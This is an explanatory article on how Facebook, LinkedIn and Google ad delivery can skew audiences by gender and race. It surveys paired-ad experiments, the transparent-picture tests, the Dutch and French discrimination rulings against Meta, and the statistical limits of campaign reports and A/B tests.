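Equal budgets also cancel out differences in overall popularity. Suppose the platform predicts that everyone is twice as likely to click the first ad as the second. Under the bidding rule described earlier, the first campaign would at first bid twice as much for everyone. It would then run out of money too soon, so the platform would double λ, and both campaigns would end up making the same bids. In this simple auction, the audiences differ only if the platform expects the two ads to appeal to different people.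 Close auctions can turn a small difference in bids into a large one in delivery, so the gap between the audiences does not measure how much the platform's predictions for the two ads differ.

### Pictures, words and links

For *Discrimination through optimization*, researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Southern California and the non-profit Upturn spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads. For many of the tests, they built audiences from lists of a million random phone numbers, and each list matched about 220,000 Facebook users. Most ads ran for about six hours on a budget of $20 a day, with link clicks as the objective. The team counted the people each ad reached rather than impressions, and tested differences at the 99% confidence level.

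The team first removed the words from the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads mentioned earlier and replaced the pictures with blank ones, which left little more than a link to bodybuilding.com or elle.com. The bodybuilding audience was 48% male and the cosmetics audience 40% male, so the link alone produced a modest gap.

Putting the words back made little difference to who saw the ads, but the pictures had a very large effect. With them restored, the cosmetics ad's audience was over 90% female. The paper gives several figures for the bodybuilding ad's audience, from over 75% to 91% male.

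The team also swapped the pictures, pairing a bodybuilding photo with text about cosmetics and a cosmetics photo with text about bodybuilding. The ad with the bodybuilding photo reached men and women about equally, but the ad with the cosmetics photo still went mostly to women, despite its bodybuilding headline, text and link. Facebook's system evidently used more than the picture, but the experiment does not show how it combined the parts of the ad.

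Facebook's software might have produced these results by identifying what the pictures showed and predicting who would be interested, or by starting without a prediction and learning from how the first few viewers responded. The early skew described above favours the first explanation.

In a further test, the team ran the original pair of ads for about six and a half hours, then swapped their pictures while the ads were still running. Within an hour, the gender proportions had reversed. Men's and women's click-through rates did not change significantly, so a shift in clicks is unlikely to have caused the reversal. But clicks are only one kind of reaction, and a small campaign gets few of them in an hour.

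### Pictures that only software could see

To rule out viewers' reactions altogether, the team needed ads that looked the same to people but different to a computer. Some image formats store a transparency value for every pixel. An almost completely transparent picture looks like a white square on a white page, but the file still contains the original image.

The team chose five pictures stereotypically likely to appeal to men and five stereotypically likely to appeal to women. It then made a copy of each that was 98% transparent, rather than fully transparent, because Facebook's upload system treated all fully transparent pictures as the same file and rejected the duplicates. Five completely blank pictures, added for comparison, brought the total to 25 ads, all with the same headline, text, link and bidding strategy.

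These campaigns used the reach goal. In campaigns for clicks, Facebook adjusted the contrast of the transparent pictures, which made them visible again. The researchers targeted some of the reach ads at themselves and confirmed that only a white square appeared.

| Hidden or visible picture | Male share, phone-number audiences | Male share, all US users |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically masculine | Over 43% | About 58% |
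| Stereotypically feminine | 39% | About 44% |

The gap between the masculine and feminine sets was statistically significant even for the transparent copies. The team found no significant difference between the transparent copies and the visible originals in either audience.

People who saw the transparent ads all saw the same words beside a white square. If more men than women responded to the ads with hidden masculine pictures, that could only have been chance. The ads differed systematically only in their image files, where software could detect the hidden pictures but people could not. Facebook's software must therefore have used information from the pictures to choose the audience.

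The software probably learned to associate certain pictures with men or women from how people had responded to earlier ads. The test shows that it could apply such an association to a new ad before anyone had responded to it.

The gap was wider when the ads were open to all US users. The team had expected this, because a larger audience gives the system more people to choose from. An advertiser that targets broadly to be inclusive may therefore leave more room for skewed delivery.

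### Music, jobs and homes

Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so the team inferred it from location. Using North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, the team uploaded lists of white voters from Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham, and Black voters from Charlotte, Greensboro and two other areas. If Facebook reported that someone in Raleigh had seen the ad, that person was probably one of the white voters. About 10% of delivery fell outside the chosen areas, and the method can mislabel people who have moved.

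Three ads for lists of the year's best albums reached audiences that were 45% white for a general list, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. Many people would regard this as useful because it connects listeners with music they may like, but the same process is harder to defend for job ads.

The team then advertised eleven kinds of job, including lawyer, nurse, janitor and taxi driver, with links to real vacancies. It ran five versions of the ad for each job, picturing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. The team set every ad to optimise for clicks, run for 24 hours and target the same audience.

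The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. Ads for janitors went mostly to women and mostly to Black users. Most of the differences between jobs remained statistically significant after the team corrected for making 55 comparisons.

Competition from other advertisers cannot by itself explain why one audience was 10% female and another 85%, since all the ads competed for the same people on the same day. But the ads differed in their text, pictures and links, and the test does not show which of these mattered most. It also covers only the team's own ads, so another employer's lumber ad might have a different audience.

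The housing ads show why a comparison ad is necessary. The team advertised cheap and luxury homes, for rent and for sale, to voter lists that were half white and half Black. To remove the effect of local housing markets, it ran every ad twice, the second time swapping the places that the Black and white voters came from.

The estimated audience was 27% white for luxury rentals and 49% white for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad with no housing content, which linked to Google's home page, had an audience a little over 70% Black. Compared with that ad, the luxury rental ad was hardly skewed, and the cheap-house ad leaned toward white users by about 20 points. Compared with the uploaded lists, the luxury rental ad looks heavily skewed toward Black users, and the cheap-house ad looks balanced. The housing ads showed little skew by gender.

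The person pictured in an ad can also affect who sees it. For *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022), Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues ran Facebook ads with stock photos and computer-generated faces that differed in age, gender and race. Facebook showed pictures of Black people more often to Black users and pictures of older people more often to older users, but pictures of young women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over.

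### Jobs with the same qualifications

A platform could defend the lumber result by arguing that more men than women are qualified for the work. US employment law sometimes allows employers to consider such differences. Imana and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of jobs that require similar qualifications but have workforces with different gender mixes. An algorithm that used only qualifications should deliver the two ads in a pair to similar audiences, while one that had learned existing employment patterns should skew each ad toward the gender that already dominates that workforce.

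| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: about 14% of technical staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women hold 17.9% of sales jobs at US car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women hold 62% of sales jobs at US jewellery shops |

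The figures vary in quality. The one for Domino's comes from a pay-gap report on stores in Britain, although the advertised job was in North Carolina. Those for sales staff describe whole industries, not the two employers. The test only requires the figures to predict the direction of the skew in each pair, and they are good enough for that.

In February 2021, Imana and colleagues ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn, three times on each platform with different audiences. The ads showed company logos or offices rather than people, and each campaign had a budget of $50. They used the conversions option on Facebook and, on LinkedIn, an option meant to reach people likely to view or click on a job ad.

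On Facebook, all nine runs had a statistically significant gap in the predicted direction. The Domino's ad reached relatively more men than the Instacart ad, the Nvidia ad more than the Netflix ad, and the car dealer's ad more than the jeweller's. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs had no significant gap. The other only just reached significance, and the paper is inconsistent about whether its gap went in the expected direction. Nine tests at the 95% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive if no skew exists.

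LinkedIn does not tell advertisers the gender of the people who see an ad. The researchers inferred it from location, much as the Facebook team had inferred race, by uploading men from half of North Carolina's counties and women from the other half. LinkedIn also withholds the location when an ad has very few viewers in a county. This removed between 31% and 44% of the impressions in one set of runs, which left the following numbers:

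| LinkedIn ad | Men | Women | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino's | 241 | 233 | 50.8% |
| Instacart | 194 | 232 | 45.5% |
| Nvidia | 232 | 258 | 47.3% |
| Netflix | 240 | 272 | 46.9% |
| Leith Automotive | 145 | 160 | 47.5% |
| Reeds Jewelers | 192 | 166 | 53.6% |

Imana and colleagues test each gap with a standard formula:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are one gender's shares of the two audiences, p is its share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant. For the two driver ads, the gap is 5.3 percentage points and the denominator is about 3.3 points, so Z is 1.6, which is not significant.

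At these sample sizes, a gap has to exceed roughly six to eight points to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a modest skew on LinkedIn. There is no consistent sign of such a skew, though. The driver ads leaned the way existing employment would predict, but the sales ads leaned the other way and the engineering ads hardly differed. Facebook's gaps were much clearer, with a Z of at least 11 for the sales ads.

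The contrast between the platforms shows that the method does not automatically find skew, but it does not show why they differ. LinkedIn may predict responses differently, or the gender difference in interest in these jobs may have been smaller among its users. The ads also differed slightly, since some of the Facebook ads used text from the real job descriptions while the LinkedIn ads had generic headlines. But Imana and colleagues found similar results when they tried generic headlines for the engineering ads on Facebook.

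### Changing the goal from conversions to reach

Imana and colleagues also repeated the Facebook tests with reach as the advertiser's goal. If the goal were the only cause of the skew, switching to reach should have removed it.

| | Conversions | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Driver ads, runs with a significant gap | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Engineering ads, runs with a significant gap | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sales ads, runs with a significant gap | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

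The skew shrank for all three kinds of job but did not disappear, so the goal seems to have contributed to it without being its only source. The evidence for the reduction is weaker than the evidence for the skew, because the researchers report no significance test for the change. They also ran the two goals at different times with different groups of users, though this matters less than it would for single ads because each result is the difference between two ads that ran together.

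Another part of Meta's auction formula may explain why delivery can be skewed even in a reach campaign, where the advertiser asks only for people to see the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* reports that Facebook at the time defined the third component of total value, "ad quality and relevance", partly by how interesting or useful a particular user would find the ad. A prediction about that user could therefore affect the auction even if the advertiser had not asked for clicks. The transparent pictures, which also ran under the reach goal, fit this explanation.

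An invented example shows how the two goals could produce this pattern. In a reach campaign, the bid is worth 5 cents for everyone, but the relevance score adds 1 cent for men and nothing for women. If the best rival's total value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 cents, the ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 50% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, its audience is 54.5% male. If the goal changes to clicks, the bid times the predicted click rate might be worth 5 cents for men and 4 cents for women. The same relevance scores bring the totals to 6 and 4 cents, so the ad wins 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women, and its audience is 60% male.

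This is the closest these experiments come to testing whether the campaign's goal drives the skew. Unlike the state agency's records, they do not compare a campaign that maximises clicks with one that maximises a later action. Imana and colleagues write that their automated bidding under the conversions option maximised clicks, so their "conversion" runs may be closer to what this reference calls click-maximising campaigns. Nobody has yet used paired ads to confirm that switching from clicks to conversions can reverse a skew.

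The skew persisted under the reach goal. Imana and colleagues argue that when an employer asks only for reach, the platform cannot avoid responsibility for skew by saying that it was following instructions. They add that even in a conversions campaign, the platform decides how to carry out the instruction and which data to use.

### Predicted interest and real interest

The paired ads show that an ad's content changes who sees it, even when the advertiser's choices and the competition are the same, but they don't show that the platform's predictions are wrong. Women may have been more interested than men in driving for Instacart, perhaps because they were more likely to have used the service. Facebook could have predicted this correctly and shown them the ad more often. It could also have produced the same audiences by predicting a difference that did not exist, because it had learned from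 the jobs men and women already held.

Controlling for qualifications does not show whether the predictions are accurate, because two people can be equally qualified for a job without being equally interested in it. To find out, researchers would have to show both ads to randomly chosen people and compare their responses. A reach campaign is a poor substitute, since its audience can also be skewed. *Discrimination through optimization* suggests, as a possible remedy, that platforms could switch off optimisation for some ads and deliver them to a random sample. The responses would also show whether men and women respond differently to the ads.

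Accurate predictions would not necessarily make the skew lawful. Imana and colleagues argue that US law can excuse unequal delivery if it reflects qualifications needed for the job, but that a higher chance of clicking is not a qualification. But it is unclear whether Title VII, the relevant part of US employment law, covers advertising platforms at all. Platforms may also claim protection under Section 230, which shields them from liability for content supplied by others, though that protection may not apply if the algorithm itself creates the skew.

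Even a prediction that is right for most people can exclude someone who would have wanted the job. *Discrimination through optimization* points out that anyone can choose to read a newspaper or watch a television programme aimed at another group, but a Facebook user cannot easily look through the ads meant for other people. Facebook lets users remove some of the interests it has inferred about them, but they cannot correct an inference that they are *not* interested in, say, working at a lumber yard. They may never learn that the employer was willing to show them the ad.

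### European job ads and the Dutch ruling

Tests in Europe found similar patterns. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes an experiment with job ads on Facebook and Google, and concludes that the platforms' optimisation was discriminatory. Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, ran a larger set of tests on Facebook that became evidence in legal complaints.

Global Witness paid to run ads for real vacancies in the Netherlands, France, Ireland, the United Kingdom, India and South Africa. The ads came from the job site Indeed, used gender-neutral wording and pictures, and ran for about a week, according to Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, in an interview for Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). According to HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on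 job ad algorithm*, the audience was 91% male for mechanic jobs and 79% female for preschool teaching jobs.

These tests show how much audiences can differ between ads for ordinary jobs, but they are less controlled than the paired-ad experiments on Facebook and LinkedIn. Mechanics and preschool teachers need different training, and men may be more likely to have trained as mechanics and women as preschool teachers. It is therefore impossible to tell from the audiences whether Facebook was using qualifications, predicted interest or a stereotype. According to Global Witness, Facebook responded that its system uses various kinds of information to try to show people the ads that will interest them most.

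Bureau Clara Wichmann took the Dutch results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears complaints under the country's equal treatment laws. On 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta Platforms Ireland, which runs Facebook advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender. The law firm Prakken d'Oliveira explains the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. Showing job ads on Facebook counts as a service, so its provider must not discriminate. The Institute decided that Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta then had to rebut.

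Meta did not rebut the case against it, although it had evidence about how its algorithm works that no outsider had. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) quotes the ruling as saying that Meta accepted that gender can be part of the algorithm and had not refuted the claim that this could promote stereotyping. According to Bannor, Meta also said at the hearing that the algorithm uses age, interests and location. Throughout the case, Meta maintained that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

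The finding did not depend on any intention to discriminate. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains indirect discrimination as a seemingly neutral practice that affects one gender disproportionately. An algorithm that optimises only for likely clicks can meet that description. The Institute also held that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm, which makes the company responsible for checking for unintended skew.

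Global Witness had also found that Facebook showed some ads more to certain age groups than to others, but the Institute did not uphold the complaint of age discrimination.

Meta declined to comment on the decision. It had earlier told CNN that it does not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender. This restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories, but it covers only targeting, and the Dutch ruling concerns delivery. *Discrimination through optimization* warns that restrictions on targeting may increase the influence of delivery by pushing advertisers toward larger audiences. Meta had also changed its delivery system in the United States after a legal settlement.

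The Défenseur des droits, a French authority, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, finding indirect discrimination based on sex. Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads* reports that Global Witness brought the case with two women's organisations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures. The authority recommended that Meta make the delivery of job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis.

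The Dutch ruling is not legally binding. Experts told CNN that a court would have to consider it if the dispute went further, and a Dutch lawyer said it could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. When Anadolu Ajansı reviewed the dispute on 16 October 2026, twenty months after the ruling, it reported no Dutch court judgment or fine.

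## What campaign reports cannot show about causes

Paired ads can isolate the platform's part in a skew, but someone has to plan and pay for them in advance. An advertiser that wonders afterwards why its campaign reached more men usually has only the platform's report, which gives totals for labelled groups, such as men or people aged 25 to 34. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, note that advertisers never see how individuals responded.

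| What the advertiser sees for each group | What stays hidden |
|---|---|
| Impressions | Which eligible people never saw the ad, and whether they would have clicked |
| Clicks and conversions | The response the platform predicted from each person |
| Spending | What other advertisers bid, including in the auctions the campaign lost |

Spending by group on Google Search is less informative than it looks because, as Corpus and Koenecke explain, the report assigns each dollar to the group of the person who clicked. Someone who saw the ad but didn't click adds nothing to the spending recorded for their group, however strong the competition to reach them was.

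Braun and Schwartz warn that a platform may not save the criteria it used to choose a campaign's audience, in which case even its own staff could not reconstruct them later.

### Click rates come from people the auction chose

Whether engagement explains the skew depends on each group's baseline engagement rate, but the campaign report gives only the click-through rate among people who saw the ad. The auction selected those people partly because the platform predicted they would click, so the two rates can be very different.

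Suppose 100 men and 100 women are online. Each is either keen, with a CTR of 8%, or lukewarm, with a CTR of 3%. The platform predicts both rates correctly and a click is worth $1, so the campaign bids 8 cents for a keen person and 3 cents for a lukewarm one. The table shows three invented markets.

| | Women cost more | Men keener, cheap impressions | Men keener, expensive impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
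| Keen men / keen women | 50% / 50% | 60% / 40% | 60% / 40% |
| Price of an impression, men / women | 2 cents / 4 cents | 2 cents / 2 cents | 4 cents / 4 cents |
| Baseline CTR, men / women | 5.5% / 5.5% | 6% / 5% | 6% / 5% |
| Impressions, men / women | 100 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 40 |
| Male share | 67% | 50% | 60% |
| Reported CTR, men / women | 5.5% / 8% | 6% / 5% | 8% / 8% |

When showing ads to women costs more, the campaign wins the auctions for all the men but only for the women most likely to click. The women who see the ad then click more often than the men who see it, even though men and women are equally interested overall. An advertiser might conclude that the platform was withholding the ad from the more interested group. The STEM careers ad, which women clicked more often but saw less often, fits this pattern.

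When more men than women are keen and everyone costs 2 cents, the report shows a real difference in click-through rate (CTR) but no skew, because the bids for keen and less keen people are both high enough to win. If the price rises to 4 cents, the campaign wins only keen people, so the ad reaches more men, but both groups have the same CTR. A visible gap in CTR is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for skew.

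Selection can also make a real gap look smaller. In the earlier example of people who had recently visited business websites, men's baseline CTR was 5% and women's was 4%, so men's was 25% higher. If rival bids are spread evenly between 0 and 10 cents, the ad appears disproportionately to recent visitors, and the report shows 6.8% for men and 6.0% for women, so men's CTR looks only 13% higher. In the state agency's click campaign, spending suggested that men's CTR was only about 5% higher. The difference among everyone who searched may have been larger, in which case engagement could more easily explain the size of the skew.

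In the market where women cost more to reach, an advertiser could have identified the cause from spending, since the report would show $20 per thousand impressions for men and $40 for women. That works only because every woman in that market costs the same to reach. When prices vary, the average price paid can be lower for the group that is harder to reach, as in the worked example.

### Three causes, one report

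Differences in engagement, mistaken predictions and competition can all produce exactly the same totals. Take the market where impressions cost 4 cents and 60 of the 100 men are keen. The campaign reaches those 60 men and only 40 women. There are at least three possible reasons for the shortfall:

- **Engagement:** only 40 of the women are keen, and the campaign reaches all of them.
- **Prediction:** 60 of the women are keen, but the platform mistakes 20 of them for lukewarm and bids 3 cents.
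- **Competition:** 60 of the women are keen, but a rival bids 9 cents for 20 of them.

In each case, the report shows a 60% male audience, an 8% CTR for both groups, and a cost of 4 cents per impression and 50 cents per click. No statistical method could identify the cause from these totals, and running the same campaign for longer would only produce more data of the same kind.

Changing the campaign can help a little in identifying the cause. If the advertiser offered $1.25 per click, its bid for people the platform considers likely to click would rise to 10 cents. The campaign would then win the 20 women its rival had been taking, and delivery would become even. Under the other two explanations, delivery would stay 60% male. Results are seldom this clear in real markets, because a higher bid also brings in people with lower predicted click rates.

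### Inside Meta's own tests

Researchers who work for a platform can see far more than its advertisers can. Burtch and colleagues used Meta's internal data to examine the audiences in two kinds of test that the company sells. Three of the five researchers are full-time Meta employees who own its stock, and Burtch works there part-time. They have an interest in the tests' reputation, but no outsider could have done the analysis.

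A Lift test measures what a campaign achieves compared with not running it. Meta randomly divides users into a test group, which can see the ad, and a control group, which cannot. The auction runs the same way for both. If the ad wins an auction for someone in the control group, Meta removes it just before it appears and shows the next-best ad instead. The test then compares how many people in each group converted, whether or not they saw the ad.

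An A/B test compares two or more campaigns. Meta randomly assigns each user to one campaign and withholds the others. Within each campaign, the delivery system still chooses who sees the ad, and the test counts only results that Meta attributes to the ad. If the system chooses different kinds of people for each campaign, which marketing researchers call "divergent delivery", the results mix the effect of the ad with the effect of its audience.

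Burtch and colleagues checked 86 characteristics of the users in each test. Fourteen were ordinary facts such as gender, age group, language and type of phone. The other 72 were the numbers in Meta's "user embedding", a mathematical summary of a person's behaviour that the company uses to rank ads. They measured each gap as a standardised mean difference:

Standardised difference = (average in one audience − average in the other) / standard deviation

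Researchers often treat a value above 0.2 as meaningful. For gender, 0.2 corresponds to a gap of about ten percentage points, such as between an audience that is 55% male and one that is 45% male.

| | Lift tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 3,204 | 181,890 |
| Statistically significant differences (chance alone would give 5%) | 5% | 25% |
| Standardised differences above 0.2 | 0.16% | 22% |

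The figures for standardised differences exaggerate the contrast between lift tests and A/B tests. Lift tests included nearly five million people on average, while some A/B tests contributed as few as 30 sampled impressions per version. In samples that small, two audiences drawn from the same population would differ by more than 0.2 about 44% of the time by chance. The share of significant differences is a fairer comparison because significance tests allow for sample size. It still shows a clear imbalance in the A/B tests.

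Balance in a Lift test means that the test group resembles the control group, not that Meta delivers ads evenly. A campaign could reach an audience that was 90% male and still pass, because the same selection would have applied to the control group. Lift tests measure what people do without the ad, but they do not fill the main gap in the report, which is how often the people the system passed over would have clicked on it.

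### Matching the settings

Many of the A/B tests compared campaigns that differed on purpose, for example in their target audience or budget. Burtch and colleagues therefore looked separately at tests where both versions had the same goal, and then at those that also had the same target audience, budget and bidding settings. The table shows the percentage of standardised differences above 0.2. Meta's awareness goal includes reach campaigns, and its traffic goal is for website visits.

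| Campaign goal | Same goal | Same goal, audience, budget and bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 12.1% | 5.1% |
| Conversions | 16.8% | 14.4% |
| Leads | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Engagement | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Traffic | 26.3% | 28.8% |

Awareness campaigns with matched settings were much better balanced, but there was little or no difference for the other goals. Burtch and colleagues explain that the people likely to convert may differ from one ad to the next, which matters less in a reach campaign. The table shows the size of the differences but not their direction, so it can't be used to test whether clicks and conversions favour different genders.

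The researchers then kept only the awareness tests that compared single still images and showed the ad to each person about once. Repeated showings can unbalance an audience because the people who are online most see the ad most. Only three tests remained, and none of their standardised differences exceeded 0.2. A search through two further years of data found 17 more tests, in which about 3% of the differences exceeded 0.2. In both sets, about 5% of differences were statistically significant, as expected by chance.

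These filters could not confirm that both versions ran at the same times or in the same places. Placement matters because an advertiser can let Meta decide whether an ad appears on Facebook or Instagram, which have different users. One of the researchers therefore ran a new test of five images. All five had the same schedule and budget, a reach goal, a limit of one showing per person per week, and placement only in the Facebook news feed. The audiences showed no detectable imbalance. But the team checked only 1% of the 1.8 million impressions, or roughly 3,600 per image, so it would usually have missed a gender gap of less than about two percentage points.

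### What can an A/B test prove?

Braun and Schwartz had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the advertiser's side. In 2018, they worked with the City of Detroit on ads to recruit data analysts and police officers. They used Facebook's own testing tool to target everyone aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, and the ads reached 96,150 people. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw ads about a domestic violence officer but 47.4% of those who saw ads about a patrol officer. The tool had randomly assigned which ads each person could be shown, but it had not randomised who actually saw them.

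They argue that balance on gender and age would not have solved the problem, because the platform chooses people using much more detailed information. Their paper gives an example of how hidden differences can reverse a result. An audience contains "poets" and "quants", and an ad based on words competes with one based on numbers. The effects are the extra responses each ad produces, on an invented scale.

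| | Words ad | Numbers ad |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on poets | 12 | 8 |
| Effect on quants | 31 | 29 |
| Share of quants among people who see it | 42% | 74% |
| Average effect | 20 | 24 |

The words ad works better on both poets and quants, but the numbers ad looks better overall because more of its audience are quants, who respond strongly to either ad. This is Simpson's paradox, in which combining groups reverses a pattern that holds within each of them. The advertiser could not detect the reversal because the report does not separate poets from quants. Results for men and women in an ordinary campaign report have the same problem, because the auction may have selected different kinds of men and women.

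In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these A/B testing tools. Most of the studies were wrongly described as randomised experiments and their findings as causal, and this had not become noticeably rarer over time. They call the problem "inherent confoundedness", meaning that nobody can tell whether people responded because of the ad itself or because the algorithm chose people who were likely to respond.

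Burtch and colleagues agree that ordinary A/B tests mix the two effects, but regard this as intentional. An advertiser that plans to run the winning ad on Meta wants to know how the ad and the delivery system perform together. Braun and Schwartz also accept using the tests for this purpose. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), a summary of their work, they are concerned about people who present the results as if they came from balanced experiments.

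Researchers still disagree about whether careful settings can make a test balanced enough to isolate the ad's effect. Braun and Schwartz call such claims "at best, conjecture". They cite an earlier attempt by Orazi and Johnston, who used the reach goal but still got audiences that differed by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues reply that Orazi and Johnston let Meta choose the placement. They also show that balance was no worse in tests where one ad got significantly more clicks, which makes it less likely that their ads were too similar to attract different audiences.

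The evidence from Meta weakens the claim that balance is impossible, but it comes from 21 tests with unusually strict settings. It also does not rule out small skews. The gap of about four points between the phone-number audiences in the experiment with transparent pictures is a standardised difference of only 0.08. Burtch and colleagues say that no settings guarantee balance and that an A/B test should be one piece of evidence among several. For campaigns that maximise clicks or conversions, their data support the critics, because the imbalance remained after they matched the settings.

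They also offer outsiders a warning sign. Advertisers can check only gender and age, but hidden characteristics tended to become unbalanced once any gender or age difference had a t-statistic above 1.5. The t-statistic is the difference divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance. With 5,000 impressions per ad, a gap of 1.5 percentage points in the male share would reach that threshold. The rule is so strict that, with one check for gender and six for age groups, a perfectly balanced test would fail about six times in ten if the checks were independent. A test that passes may still have unbalanced hidden characteristics.

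### Errors in the gender labels

The examples so far have assumed that the labels are correct. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025) proved that, under their assumptions, wrong labels in a paired-ad test make real skew look smaller but do not create skew where none exists.

In an invented example, an auditor targets 1,000 people labelled male and 1,000 labelled female, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. One ad reaches 12% of the actual men and 8% of the actual women. A neutral comparison ad reaches 10% of everyone.

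| | Skewed ad | Neutral ad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real men / real women reached | 120 / 80 | 100 / 100 | |
| Real male share | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| People labelled male / female | 112 / 88 | 100 / 100 | |
| Reported male share | 56% | 50% | 6 points |

Each labelled group contains both men and women, so the reported gap between the groups is smaller than the real gap between men and women. With the test used earlier for the job ads, the real gap is just significant (Z = 2.0) but the reported gap is not (Z = 1.2), so the auditor would miss the skew.

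Errors this large do occur when auditors estimate race. A common method estimates it from a person's surname and address. When Imana and colleagues applied this method to North Carolina voters and accepted any race with a probability above 50%, about 47% of the people labelled Black were actually white. In simulations with 10,000 targeted people and about 650 impressions per ad, the auditor missed skews that reduced the Black share of the audience from 50% to between about 46% and 37%. Larger audiences and stricter labelling narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

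If auditors know how often the labels are wrong, they can correct for the errors. In the example above, the real male share is (56% − 20%) / 60%, or 60%. Imana and colleagues propose a similar method that uses error rates measured on people whose race is known. It needs only the platform's totals, and in the simulations it detected the skews that the uncorrected test had missed.

However, the correction of dividing by 60% enlarges chance differences along with real ones. An auditor who applied the usual significance test to the corrected numbers in this example would find skew about 24% of the time when there was none, instead of 5%. Imana and colleagues leave handling this extra uncertainty to future work.

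Their proof also assumes that delivery depends on people's real characteristics and is unrelated to labelling errors. That may not hold for Google's gender labels, which come partly from online activity. Suppose the same activity determines both the label and the delivery, so that the skewed ad reaches 12% of people labelled male and 8% of those labelled female. The report then shows a 60% male audience when the real figure is 56%, so the wrong labels exaggerate the skew. An advertiser that does not know how the platform assigns labels cannot be sure whether a report overstates or understates the skew.

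### People without a label

Unknown users are unlikely to be a random sample of Google's users, because people who are logged out or leave few traces online are harder to label. Corpus and Koenecke add that search engines tend to have more logged-out users than social networks.

Unequal labelling alone can create an apparent skew. Suppose an ad reaches 100 men and 100 women, but Google labels 90 of the men and 70 of the women. The reported male share is 90 / (90 + 70), or 56%, although delivery was even.

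Missing gender labels can also distort the CTR. If the unlabelled women use Google less and are less likely to click, leaving them out makes women seem more interested than they are. The missing labels may also be related to delivery, because a platform with too little data to estimate someone's gender probably has too little to predict their clicks precisely. The gender breakdown, which might otherwise show how the platform treats these people, then leaves them out.

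Google reports how many impressions went to users whose gender is unknown. According to Corpus and Koenecke, LinkedIn and Amazon do not explicitly report missing gender labels, so an advertiser there may not know how much of its audience the gender figures cover.

### What would separate the causes

The most useful experiment would show the ad to a random sample of everyone eligible, whether or not it would have won the auction. Their clicks would measure the baseline engagement rate without selection by the auction. The platform would also record its predicted response and the highest rival bid for each person in the sample. It would need to count how many men and women were eligible, to show how much of the skew came from who was online or searching.

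The three explanations that produced identical campaign reports would now give different results:

| Reason fewer women saw the ad | CTR in the random sample, men / women | Average predicted CTR for women | Rival bids for keen women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6% / 5% | 5% | 4 cents |
| Prediction | 6% / 6% | 5% | 4 cents |
| Competition | 6% / 6% | 6% | 4 cents for 40 women, 9 cents for 20 |

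Such an experiment would need about 8,000 men and 8,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 6% and 5%. At 4 cents per impression, it would cost around $650. Conversions are rarer, so testing them would require more people. Detecting the difference between the worked example's conversion rates of 0.5% and 0.6% per impression would take about 86,000 people of each gender and cost nearly $7,000.

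Braun and Schwartz doubt that platforms will offer anything like this. Showing ads to people who are less likely to respond costs money, and the results would reveal to competitors how much the delivery algorithm is worth. An insider at a large platform recalled hearing that switching off divergent delivery in tests would take "two to three years of engineering work". A random sample for a single ad might be easier. In Lift tests, Meta already intervenes at the last step of the auction to remove the ad for the control group. However, inserting an ad that lost would mean giving up the revenue from the winning ad.

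Braun and Schwartz suggest that platforms could instead release limited information about how much a result might differ from that of a balanced test. For delivery skew, the average predicted click rate and average highest rival bid for each gender would be a useful start if they covered lost auctions as well as won ones. Averages can hide differences within each group, as the earlier examples showed, so the full distributions would be better. Neither would require the platform to identify any individual.

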